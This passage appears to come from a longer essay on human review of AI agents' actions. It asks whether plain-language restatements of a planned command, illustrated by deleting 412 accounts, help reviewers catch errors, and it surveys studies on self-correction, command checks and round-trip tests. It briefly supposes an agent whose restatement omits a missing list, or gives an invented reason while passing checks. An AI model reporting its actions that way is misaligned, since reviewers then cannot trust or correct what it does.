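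An automatic, model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which sells the product, published these figures while explaining why it had made the check the default. It reported how many dangerous commands the testers and the check stopped, but not how many safe ones, so d′ can't be calculated for either from these figures.

Users of Claude Code look harder at plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some of those rejections may come from people changing their minds or wanting something extra, but a person who sees one plan for a whole job probably reads it more carefully than the eightieth prompt of the afternoon. This suggests saving restatements for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting 412 accounts without a backup, rather than using them for actions like listing the files in a folder.

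### The plan or the command

A restatement has to come from somewhere. The agent can write it from its plan, or software can translate the command that will actually run. Suppose the agent plans to erase the accounts made in 2025 with "test" in their names, but its command gives a start date and no end date:

> Delete from `users_prod` where the creation date is 2025-01-01 or later and the name contains `test`.

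Suppose an AI agent restates its plan as "I will erase every account made in 2025 whose name has 'test' in it," but its command translates to "This will erase every account made since 1 January 2025 whose name has 'test' in it." The command would also delete matching accounts from 2026. A reader could easily miss the difference between "in" and "since", but would find it hard to overlook if the restatement gave 412 accounts and the command matched 530.

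Here is how each source deals with the three kinds of error:

| Error | Restatement written from the plan | Restatement written from the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Misunderstanding:** the company wanted the accounts switched off, not erased | Reveals it if the restatement says "erase" and the reviewer knows what the company wanted | Reveals it under the same conditions |
| **Faulty inference:** the search for "test" also finds Testa | Reveals the rule if the restatement includes it, and may give the agent's reason for choosing it | Reveals the rule but not the reason for it |
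| **Faulty execution:** the command also covers accounts from 2026 | Hides it, because the plan says 2025 | Reveals it if the translation is accurate and the reviewer remembers the request |

A good restatement would take the reason for the deletion from the plan, because the command doesn't contain it. It would take the effect from the command, because the plan doesn't determine what the command does. Software could also show the reviewer both the command's effect and the effect described in the plan, and point out any difference.

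The text of a command doesn't always show its effect either. If the agent runs a script called `cleanup.py`, "I will run cleanup.py" is an accurate restatement, but it doesn't show the reviewer what the script does. Deleting an account might also cause the database to delete its invoices, even though they don't appear in the command. In such cases, the restatement has to be based on a trial run on a copy of the data. Similarly, the description of the pizza order needed to be based on the cart, not on the agent's log.

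### Checks that need no reader

Some errors are so mechanical that software can catch them before a reviewer sees anything. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It makes three checks:

1. Does the command follow the shell's grammar?
2. Does the program that it calls exist on this computer?
3. Do the program's help pages list the options that the command uses?

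The checks use no language model and are *deterministic*, meaning that the same command on the same computer always gets the same result. On 9,930 commands, they caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, for a d′ of about 3.0. The grammar and existence checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the options check, when the software failed to find a real option in the help pages. When the software gave no verdict on one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors, but none of the planted errors involved that type.

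Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones, for instance by inventing a program name. Many would only have produced an error message. The command that deletes Testa's account is valid, so it would pass all three checks. Althoubi states that the software has no access to what the user intended, so it can't catch a misunderstanding or a bad search rule.

The other half of the study is about *silent failures*, in which an action seems to succeed but does the wrong thing. An agent can tell an editing program to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, or it can quote the text it wants to replace. If someone adds a line near the top of the file in the meantime, the line numbers point to the wrong place. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line caused 99.1% of edits by line number to corrupt the file without warning. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, because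 they stopped when the text didn't match.

The same idea would make the account deletion safer. If the agent repeats its search after the reviewer approves the deletion, the results may have changed, for example because a customer has just renamed an account "Contest Entries". If the agent instead deletes a fixed list of 412 account numbers, and stops if any name no longer matches, it can only erase accounts that were on the list when the reviewer approved it.

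### Six rules for an explanation

Software can also check the explanation itself, at least in part. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, did this for industrial sensors. When a reading looks odd, conventional software decides whether the process changed, the instrument failed or something corrupted the data on the way. It can also leave the cause undetermined. A language model then explains the decision to the operator in two or three sentences, which must pass six rules:

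1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the software decided on.
3. Every number in it also appears in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
4. The check that it recommends belongs to that cause.
5. It doesn't assert a different cause.
6. It has at most 80 words.

If a reply breaks a rule, the operator gets a standard text instead. In 1,300 attempts with four small models, 1,296 replies passed, and the other four had only a formatting error. Klymenko then rated 50 of the accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. Nobody else rated them, and with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 81% to 97%.

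The four unfaithful explanations contained errors that rules like these can't catch. Three described growing noise in a signal as a bias, and the fourth described an abrupt step as "bias or drift". Klymenko also noticed that two explanations gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the time the sensor had been stuck, but didn't count them as unfaithful for this. The explanations passed Rule 3 because the number 40 was in the evidence. An agent could likewise write that "412 engineers asked for this" when the 412 in its evidence refers to something else.

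The rules also allow explanations with almost no information. The smallest model wrote, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which mostly repeats the definition of the cause. It quoted a measurement in only 14% of its explanations, compared with 65% for the largest model. Rules for restatements would therefore also have to list the details that must appear.

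In 26 of the 260 incidents, the software picked the wrong cause, and every accepted explanation repeated the error because an explanation that named the true cause would have failed rule 2. Letting the models overrule the software would have been worse. When they had to find the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, while the software was right in 90%. The rules make explanations match the software's decisions, but someone still has to check whether those decisions are right.

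A description can follow all six rules and still leave something out. In the account deletion example, suppose the agent looked for the engineers' list of trial accounts, couldn't find it and searched for "test" instead. "I will erase the 412 accounts with 'test' in their names" would be true, but it wouldn't mention the missing list, which is the best reason to doubt that the search found the right accounts.

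### Rebuilding the action from its description

A *round-trip test* checks for missing details by turning the restatement back into an action. For the account deletion it could work like this:

1. The agent writes its command and a restatement of it.
2. A second model, which has seen neither the plan nor the command, gets the restatement and a description of the database. It writes a command of its own.
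3. Software runs both commands as searches, without deleting anything, and compares the two lists of accounts.
4. If the lists differ, the agent has to revise the restatement or the command, and the reviewer sees the accounts that are on only one list.

It is important to compare the lists and not the commands, because two programmers can write the same search in different ways.

Suppose the agent's search ignores capital letters, which is why it finds Testa, but the restatement mentions only names with "test" in them. The second model might search only for lower-case "test" and find 371 accounts. The reviewer would then see the 41 accounts missing from the second list, including Testa, a customer who is much easier to spot among 41 names than among 412.

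The test would also catch "I will remove old accounts we do not need", which follows Go-Speech's vocabulary rules. The second model would have to guess what "old" and "do not need" mean, and would probably not select the same 412 accounts.

Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool already has most of the parts needed for a round-trip check, since its English steps must work as commands. But they used it to teach people how to phrase requests, not to warn them when the rebuilt code differed from the original. We don't yet know how many faulty restatements a round trip would catch, or how often it would raise a false alarm over a harmless difference.

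This check could fail if the two language models share the same habits. A vague phrase such as "the 2025 test accounts" might lead both to search for "test" and ignore capitalization. Their lists would then match, and the restatement would pass even though it never gave the search rule. Using a model from another company, or asking for several rebuilt commands, might reduce this risk.

Matching lists also don't show why the agent chose the action. Like Kim and Lee's translator, the agent could pass the check with the right result and an invented reason.

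A bad plan would also pass if the agent restated it completely. If the agent wrote that it would erase every account from 2025 with "test" in its name, regardless of capitalization, the second model would build the same search, and both lists would include the Testa account.

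## Whether language models find their own errors by restating them

If premise 2, that writers notice missing steps when they have to supply them, also holds for language models, then models should improve their plans by restating them. Code is a good place to start because software can run the versions from before and after the restatement and compare the results.

### Models that explain their own code

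Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had models write a program, explain it in English and then revise it, which they compared to rubber-duck debugging. For database queries, the procedure was:

1. The model summarises the user's question and works out how many columns the answer needs.
2. Software runs the query. The model sees the first rows of the result and explains each part of the query.
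3. The model compares its explanation with the question. If they don't match, it rewrites the query.

One question asks for countries where English and French are official languages. The model wrote a query for countries where both languages are spoken, and its explanation of the query also left out "official". After comparing the explanation with the question, the model added the missing condition. About a quarter of the errors that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, fixed this way were wrong conditions for selecting rows. The search for "test" has the same kind of error.

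To find out what the explaining contributed, it helps to compare this procedure with one in which the model only judged whether its program was right. The table shows how many percentage points explaining added when the models had no test results to go on:

| Task | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a database query | +2.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Translate C++ code into Python | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
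| Write Python from a description | +6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Explaining the programs helped Codex but hardly helped the two newer models. Codex's 6.8-point gain on Python programs is partly misleading, because it is measured against asking Codex to judge the programs without explaining them, which had made them worse. Compared with leaving the programs alone, explaining them gained 3.0 points.

Test results helped far more than explanations did. GPT-4 translated 77.3% of the C++ programs correctly at first, 88.8% after seeing which tests its translation had failed, and 90.4% when it also explained the code. A failed test shows that the translation is wrong, so the model doesn't have to detect the error from its own explanation.

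*InspectCoder* (2025) includes a later comparison of repair methods using the model Qwen2.5-Max. Of 151 faulty programs for competition problems, the model repaired 5 when simply asked for a fix, 8 when it first explained the code line by line, and 19 when it could pause the running program and inspect it. On a set of 607 more ordinary programs, it repaired 57% with the explanation and 9% with the simple request. But the explanation method also used error messages from the tests, while the simple request included no information from running the code, so the explanation itself may account for little of the difference.

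Explaining each line may also be too narrow a check. *NL-Debugging* (2025) argues that such methods rely on local analysis of the code, which limits them on complex programs. In the account deletion, the agent could explain every line of the command correctly and still miss the mismatch between "accounts with 'test' in their names" and the "test accounts" the company asked for, because the two phrases look almost the same. The question about countries at least contained the word "official", which the model could notice was missing from its explanation.

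### Correcting reasoning without outside help

Outside programming, early results were worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

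Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that some of those studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose to 89.7%.

They also found a study in which the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the fuller description into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before reviewing its answer and 75.1% after. Similarly, an agent told to "restate the plan and say which customers it affects" might find the Testa problem because the instruction mentions customers, rather than because it restated the plan.

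Another early paper gives its main finding in its title, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), which goes on to say that the models needed to know where the error was. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, shows that it can also matter who seems to have made the error. He planted the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He then calculated a *blind spot*:

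blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 openly available models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer.

This suggests showing an agent's plan to a model in a fresh conversation, as if somebody else had written it. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and missed, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

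Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89%, even though "Wait" doesn't explain anything. So if an agent corrects its plan after restating it, the prompt to continue might have been enough without the restatement. A fair test of restatement would need a comparison group of agents that get "Wait" instead.

### What newer models do

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the answer depends on the task. One of their tasks was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Another was a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. The table shows what happened when three of the models reviewed their answers, as shares of the answers that were wrong or right at first:

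| Model | Logic: wrong answers fixed | Logic: right answers spoiled | Multiple choice: wrong answers fixed | Multiple choice: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

On the multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed many answers but ended up no more accurate. In signal detection terms, the review made it more likely to object but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the three, did tell them apart, but it still corrected only a quarter of its wrong answers.

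The account deletion has parts of both kinds. An agent can go through the list to check whether every account dates from 2025, much as it would check a set of logical conditions. But however well it restates the plan, it needs the engineers' own records to check whether they made every account.

Many current models already review their work before they answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) studied eight reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, and found that their reflections after reaching a first answer mostly confirmed it. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer were rare, mostly under 2%. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy, although harder questions could cause both.

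In November 2026, *AhaPro* described self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable, but it cited 2023 work by Huang's group. The results from Stav's group are a better guide to newer models. They suggest that reviewing an answer helps when the model can check it against something definite.

### Explaining the topic to a novice

None of these methods asks for simple language. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, comes closer. RTLC stands for "Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique", and its prompt is based on a study technique named after the physicist Richard Feynman. It tells a model to:

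1. study the material
2. explain the topic in plain words to someone who doesn't know it
3. find the gaps in the explanation and go back to the material to fill them
4. simplify and review

This is nearly premise 2 turned into a set of instructions. Morandi used it to help Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge which of two answers to a question was correct, for 350 difficult pairs. The full method also has the model make ten separate attempts and then review them all:

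| Method | Correct judgements | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with a letter only | 64.6% | |
| Teaching prompt, one attempt | 74.0% | 9.4 points |
| Teaching prompt, majority vote of ten attempts | 77.7% | 3.7 points |
| Teaching prompt, model reviews the ten attempts | 78.6% | 0.9 points |

The teaching prompt accounts for two thirds of the improvement, but the comparison is unfair. The model wrote about 480 tokens (short words or parts of words) with the teaching prompt but only about 5 with the original, just enough for a letter in a fixed format. Most of the gain may come from letting the model reason at all. Morandi also estimates that about 3 of the 9.4 points come from a stricter output format, which made the verdicts easier for software to read.

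A pilot on 50 of these pairs was fairer, because it compared the teaching prompt with three others that also allowed reasoning. One was "let's think step by step", one gave the model a list of criteria, and one had it debate with itself. The teaching prompt led by 3 to 7 points, which on 50 pairs is only two or three judgements and could easily be luck.

We also don't know which of the four instructions helped, because Morandi didn't test explaining, finding gaps and simplifying separately. Asking the model to criticise itself in the same reply, before giving its verdict, lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 70.4%, so more self-examination doesn't always help.

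The evidence for the final review is also shaky. The review and the majority vote disagreed on 24 pairs, and Morandi reports that the review was right on 18 of them. That should put it 12 pairs ahead, but the difference between 77.7% and 78.6% is only 3 pairs. The few replies that the software couldn't read would explain only part of the discrepancy.

In about a quarter of the remaining mistakes, one of the two answers was a program that stored the expected test results instead of calculating them. The model missed this in all ten attempts because it read the code but never ran it, and an explanation can't provide the results of running code.

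The model in these tests was judging someone else's answers. A model that restates its own plan will find errors harder to detect if Tsui's blind spot applies.

### Good explanations and failed questions

A model can also explain something well and then fail to use the explanation. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had five models explain 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects, from law to physics. Each model then wrote multiple-choice questions based on its own explanations, with three paraphrases of each question, and answered the questions without seeing the explanations.

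The models wrote detailed explanations but often gave wrong answers to the questions they had drawn from those explanations. Accuracy dropped most in subjects such as biology and psychology, where the models did well on MMLU-Pro, a standard exam-style test. Across models and subjects, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.36, so one explains only about 13% of the variation in the other.

The failures weren't mostly a matter of the models changing their minds. To measure consistency, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro took the answers to a question and its paraphrases and calculated:

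consistency = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) ÷ number of answers

A model that answers A, A, A and B to four wordings of the same question scores 0.75. The models averaged between 0.85 and 0.97, so they usually gave the same answer however the question was worded, even when that answer was wrong.

However, each model wrote the answer key for its own questions. If the key was wrong or the question was ambiguous, a correct answer would count as a failure. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a clear restatement as proof that an agent will act on it. An agent could write "I will keep any account with a recent login" and, fifty steps later, issue a command without that exception. Keeping the restatement in view when the agent writes the command might help.

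*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour match what they do. Such training would support premise 5, that the restatement describes the action. It wouldn't fix the search rule, because an agent that says it will search for "test" and then does so is consistent.

### When shorter answers seem to help

If simple restatements worked by making a model say less, brief answers should be more accurate too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) seems to show this. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then told seven of the models to keep their answers short, for example under 50 words for maths. On those 115 problems, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by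 3.1 points.

But Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have produced a gain. Suppose a model gets 70% of answers right with each of two prompts, and its mistakes with one are unrelated to its mistakes with the other. Of 100 questions it got wrong with the first prompt, it would get about 70 right with the second, although the second prompt is no better. In reality the mistakes would overlap and the gain would be smaller.

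A control group with some other change of wording would have shown how much of the 26 points came from brevity. Results for the other 1,370 problems, where short answers may have done harm, would also have shown this. Hakim chose the large models partly because they tended to overthink, and he calls the narrowing of the gap between large and small models an upper bound.

On reading-comprehension questions, brevity didn't narrow that gap, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these questions require the model to combine several sentences of a passage, so cutting the reasoning short causes errors. Checking a plan against a request, an exception and a list of accounts seems more like reading comprehension than a self-contained arithmetic problem.

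### Why telegraphic text is not simple language

Some users tell models to write like a caveman, leaving out grammar to save money. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on five sets of questions at several levels of compression. The mildest level, *telegraphic*, drops articles, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, the "to" in "to delete", and modal verbs such as "may" and "must".

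Some models appeared to become more accurate when they answered telegraphically. Gemma-4-E4B gained 35.3 points on a set of science and maths questions. But the scoring software extracted an answer from only 49% of the model's full replies, compared with 88% of its telegraphic ones, so the gain doesn't show that the model reasoned better.

Adeyemi and colleagues also checked whether the telegraphic replies matched what the model wrote without the restriction. To pass, the two texts had to entail each other, meaning that anyone who accepts either one must also accept the other. Among the six models they classed as non-reasoning, 51.9% of all telegraphic replies had the right answer but failed this test.

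A short text can't entail a longer one that contains extra steps, so even a perfect summary would fail, and the result doesn't mean that half of the replies distorted the reasoning. Truncating the full replies to the same length raised the figure to 80.4%, but truncation changes their content too. Adeyemi and colleagues say they measured differences in the text, not changes in what it claims. Still, a reviewer has to judge a plan from the text, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the text still contains the reasons for it.

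Telegraphic text and simple language can be close to opposites, because "if", "but", "or" and "may" are among the commonest words in English. They also carry the conditions and exceptions. Here is one instruction under the rules of the experiment:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Delete the accounts from 2025 unless a customer may need them." |
| Telegraphic | "Delete accounts 2025 customer need them." |
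| Simple | "Delete the accounts made in 2025. But keep an account if a customer may need it." |

The telegraphic version drops "unless", so it now seems to be an instruction to delete exactly the accounts that customers need. It also drops "from". "Before 2025", "since 2025" and "from 2025" would all become "2025", which would hide the error in the command that also covers accounts from 2026. The next level of compression keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, so "Do not delete" becomes "Do delete".

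The simple version is longer than the original and keeps the exception and the doubt expressed by "may". Although the Go-Speech word list also lacks "unless", it includes "but" and "if", which the telegraphic rule removes.

Models had more trouble reading telegraphic text than writing it. They were 1.5 to 3.7 times as accurate when answering a full question telegraphically as when answering a telegraphic question. A round-trip test, in which a second model rebuilds the command from the restatement, could therefore fail on a telegraphic restatement even when the plan is sound.

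### Restating what the user asked for

A model can also restate the request before it makes a plan. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that models corrected themselves better when they first turned the task into an abstract description than when they only criticised their output. The model can then compare its answer with the restated task. But if it has misunderstood the user, it will compare its answer with the wrong task, and rereading its own words can't reveal what the user meant.

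Alternatively, the model can ask the user. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account and causes an overdraft. Asking when and how to pay would have prevented this.

In one experiment, models worked on planning puzzles in which the user had goals they didn't know about. They saw the plan the user expected and had to name all the user's goals. When the prompt didn't tell them to ask questions, none of the models did. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, found every hidden goal in 15% to 56% of the puzzles, depending on the type. Prompting the models to ask questions before answering substantially improved the results for some types of puzzle. But another language model with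 a full list of the goals played the user, and real users may not be able to state everything they want.

People and models also tend to ask about different things. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied pairs of people building structures in the video game Minecraft, with one giving instructions and the other placing blocks. When an instruction mentioned "the previous one" and it wasn't clear which block that was, the human builder guessed, got it wrong, fixed it and asked "like that?". A model given the same instruction asked which block it meant. In general, people rarely asked about ambiguous words but often asked about the task, such as whether to repeat a pattern. Models asked about ambiguous words more often than people did, and about the task less often.

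Acting first and then asking "like that?" works well in Minecraft, because the builder can move the blocks. Deleting accounts without a backup can't be undone, so it's important to ask first, and restating the planned action is a way to do that.

A model has to produce some sign that a request is uncertain before it can ask a useful question about it, but it can restate the request without doing so. If an agent writes "You want me to erase these accounts", a company can reply that it only wanted them switched off, even if the agent never considered that possibility. But the company can easily say yes to a restatement without reading it closely, whereas "Erase them or switch them off?" requires it to choose.

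| Misunderstanding | A restatement reveals it if... | A question reveals it if... |
|---|---|---|
| The company wanted the accounts switched off, not erased | it says "erase" and not "remove" | the agent treats "remove" as ambiguous |
| The company forgot to mention an exception | it is specific enough to remind the company | the agent asks which accounts to keep |
| The company thinks that there is a backup | it says that nobody can get the accounts back | the agent asks whether permanent loss is acceptable |
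| The two sides mean different things by "test accounts" | it gives the search rule | the agent asks how to recognise a test account |

Software could look for some of these problems by rephrasing the request several times and checking whether the plan changes. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) describes a way to measure how much a model's responses depend on wording. Kunievsky and Evans translated requests through several languages and back into English, to change the wording but keep the meaning. They divided the variation in a model's responses into the part due to what the user wanted, the part due to the wording, and the part that occurs even when the prompt stays the same. Of the five models they tested, the larger ones usually responded more to what the user wanted, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

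Suppose an agent searches for "test" when told to "remove the test accounts", but looks for the engineers' list when told to "remove the accounts our engineers made for trials". The company would learn that the plan depends on the wording, and could say which version it meant. But if every rephrasing led to the same search, the agent might still be wrong every time. Kunievsky and Evans likewise stress that they measure consistency, not correctness.

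The agent could combine the two approaches: "I will erase 412 accounts made in 2025 with 'test' in their names, and nobody can get them back. Do any of them belong to customers?" The company still has to check the list before answering, because it may not remember that Testa is a customer.
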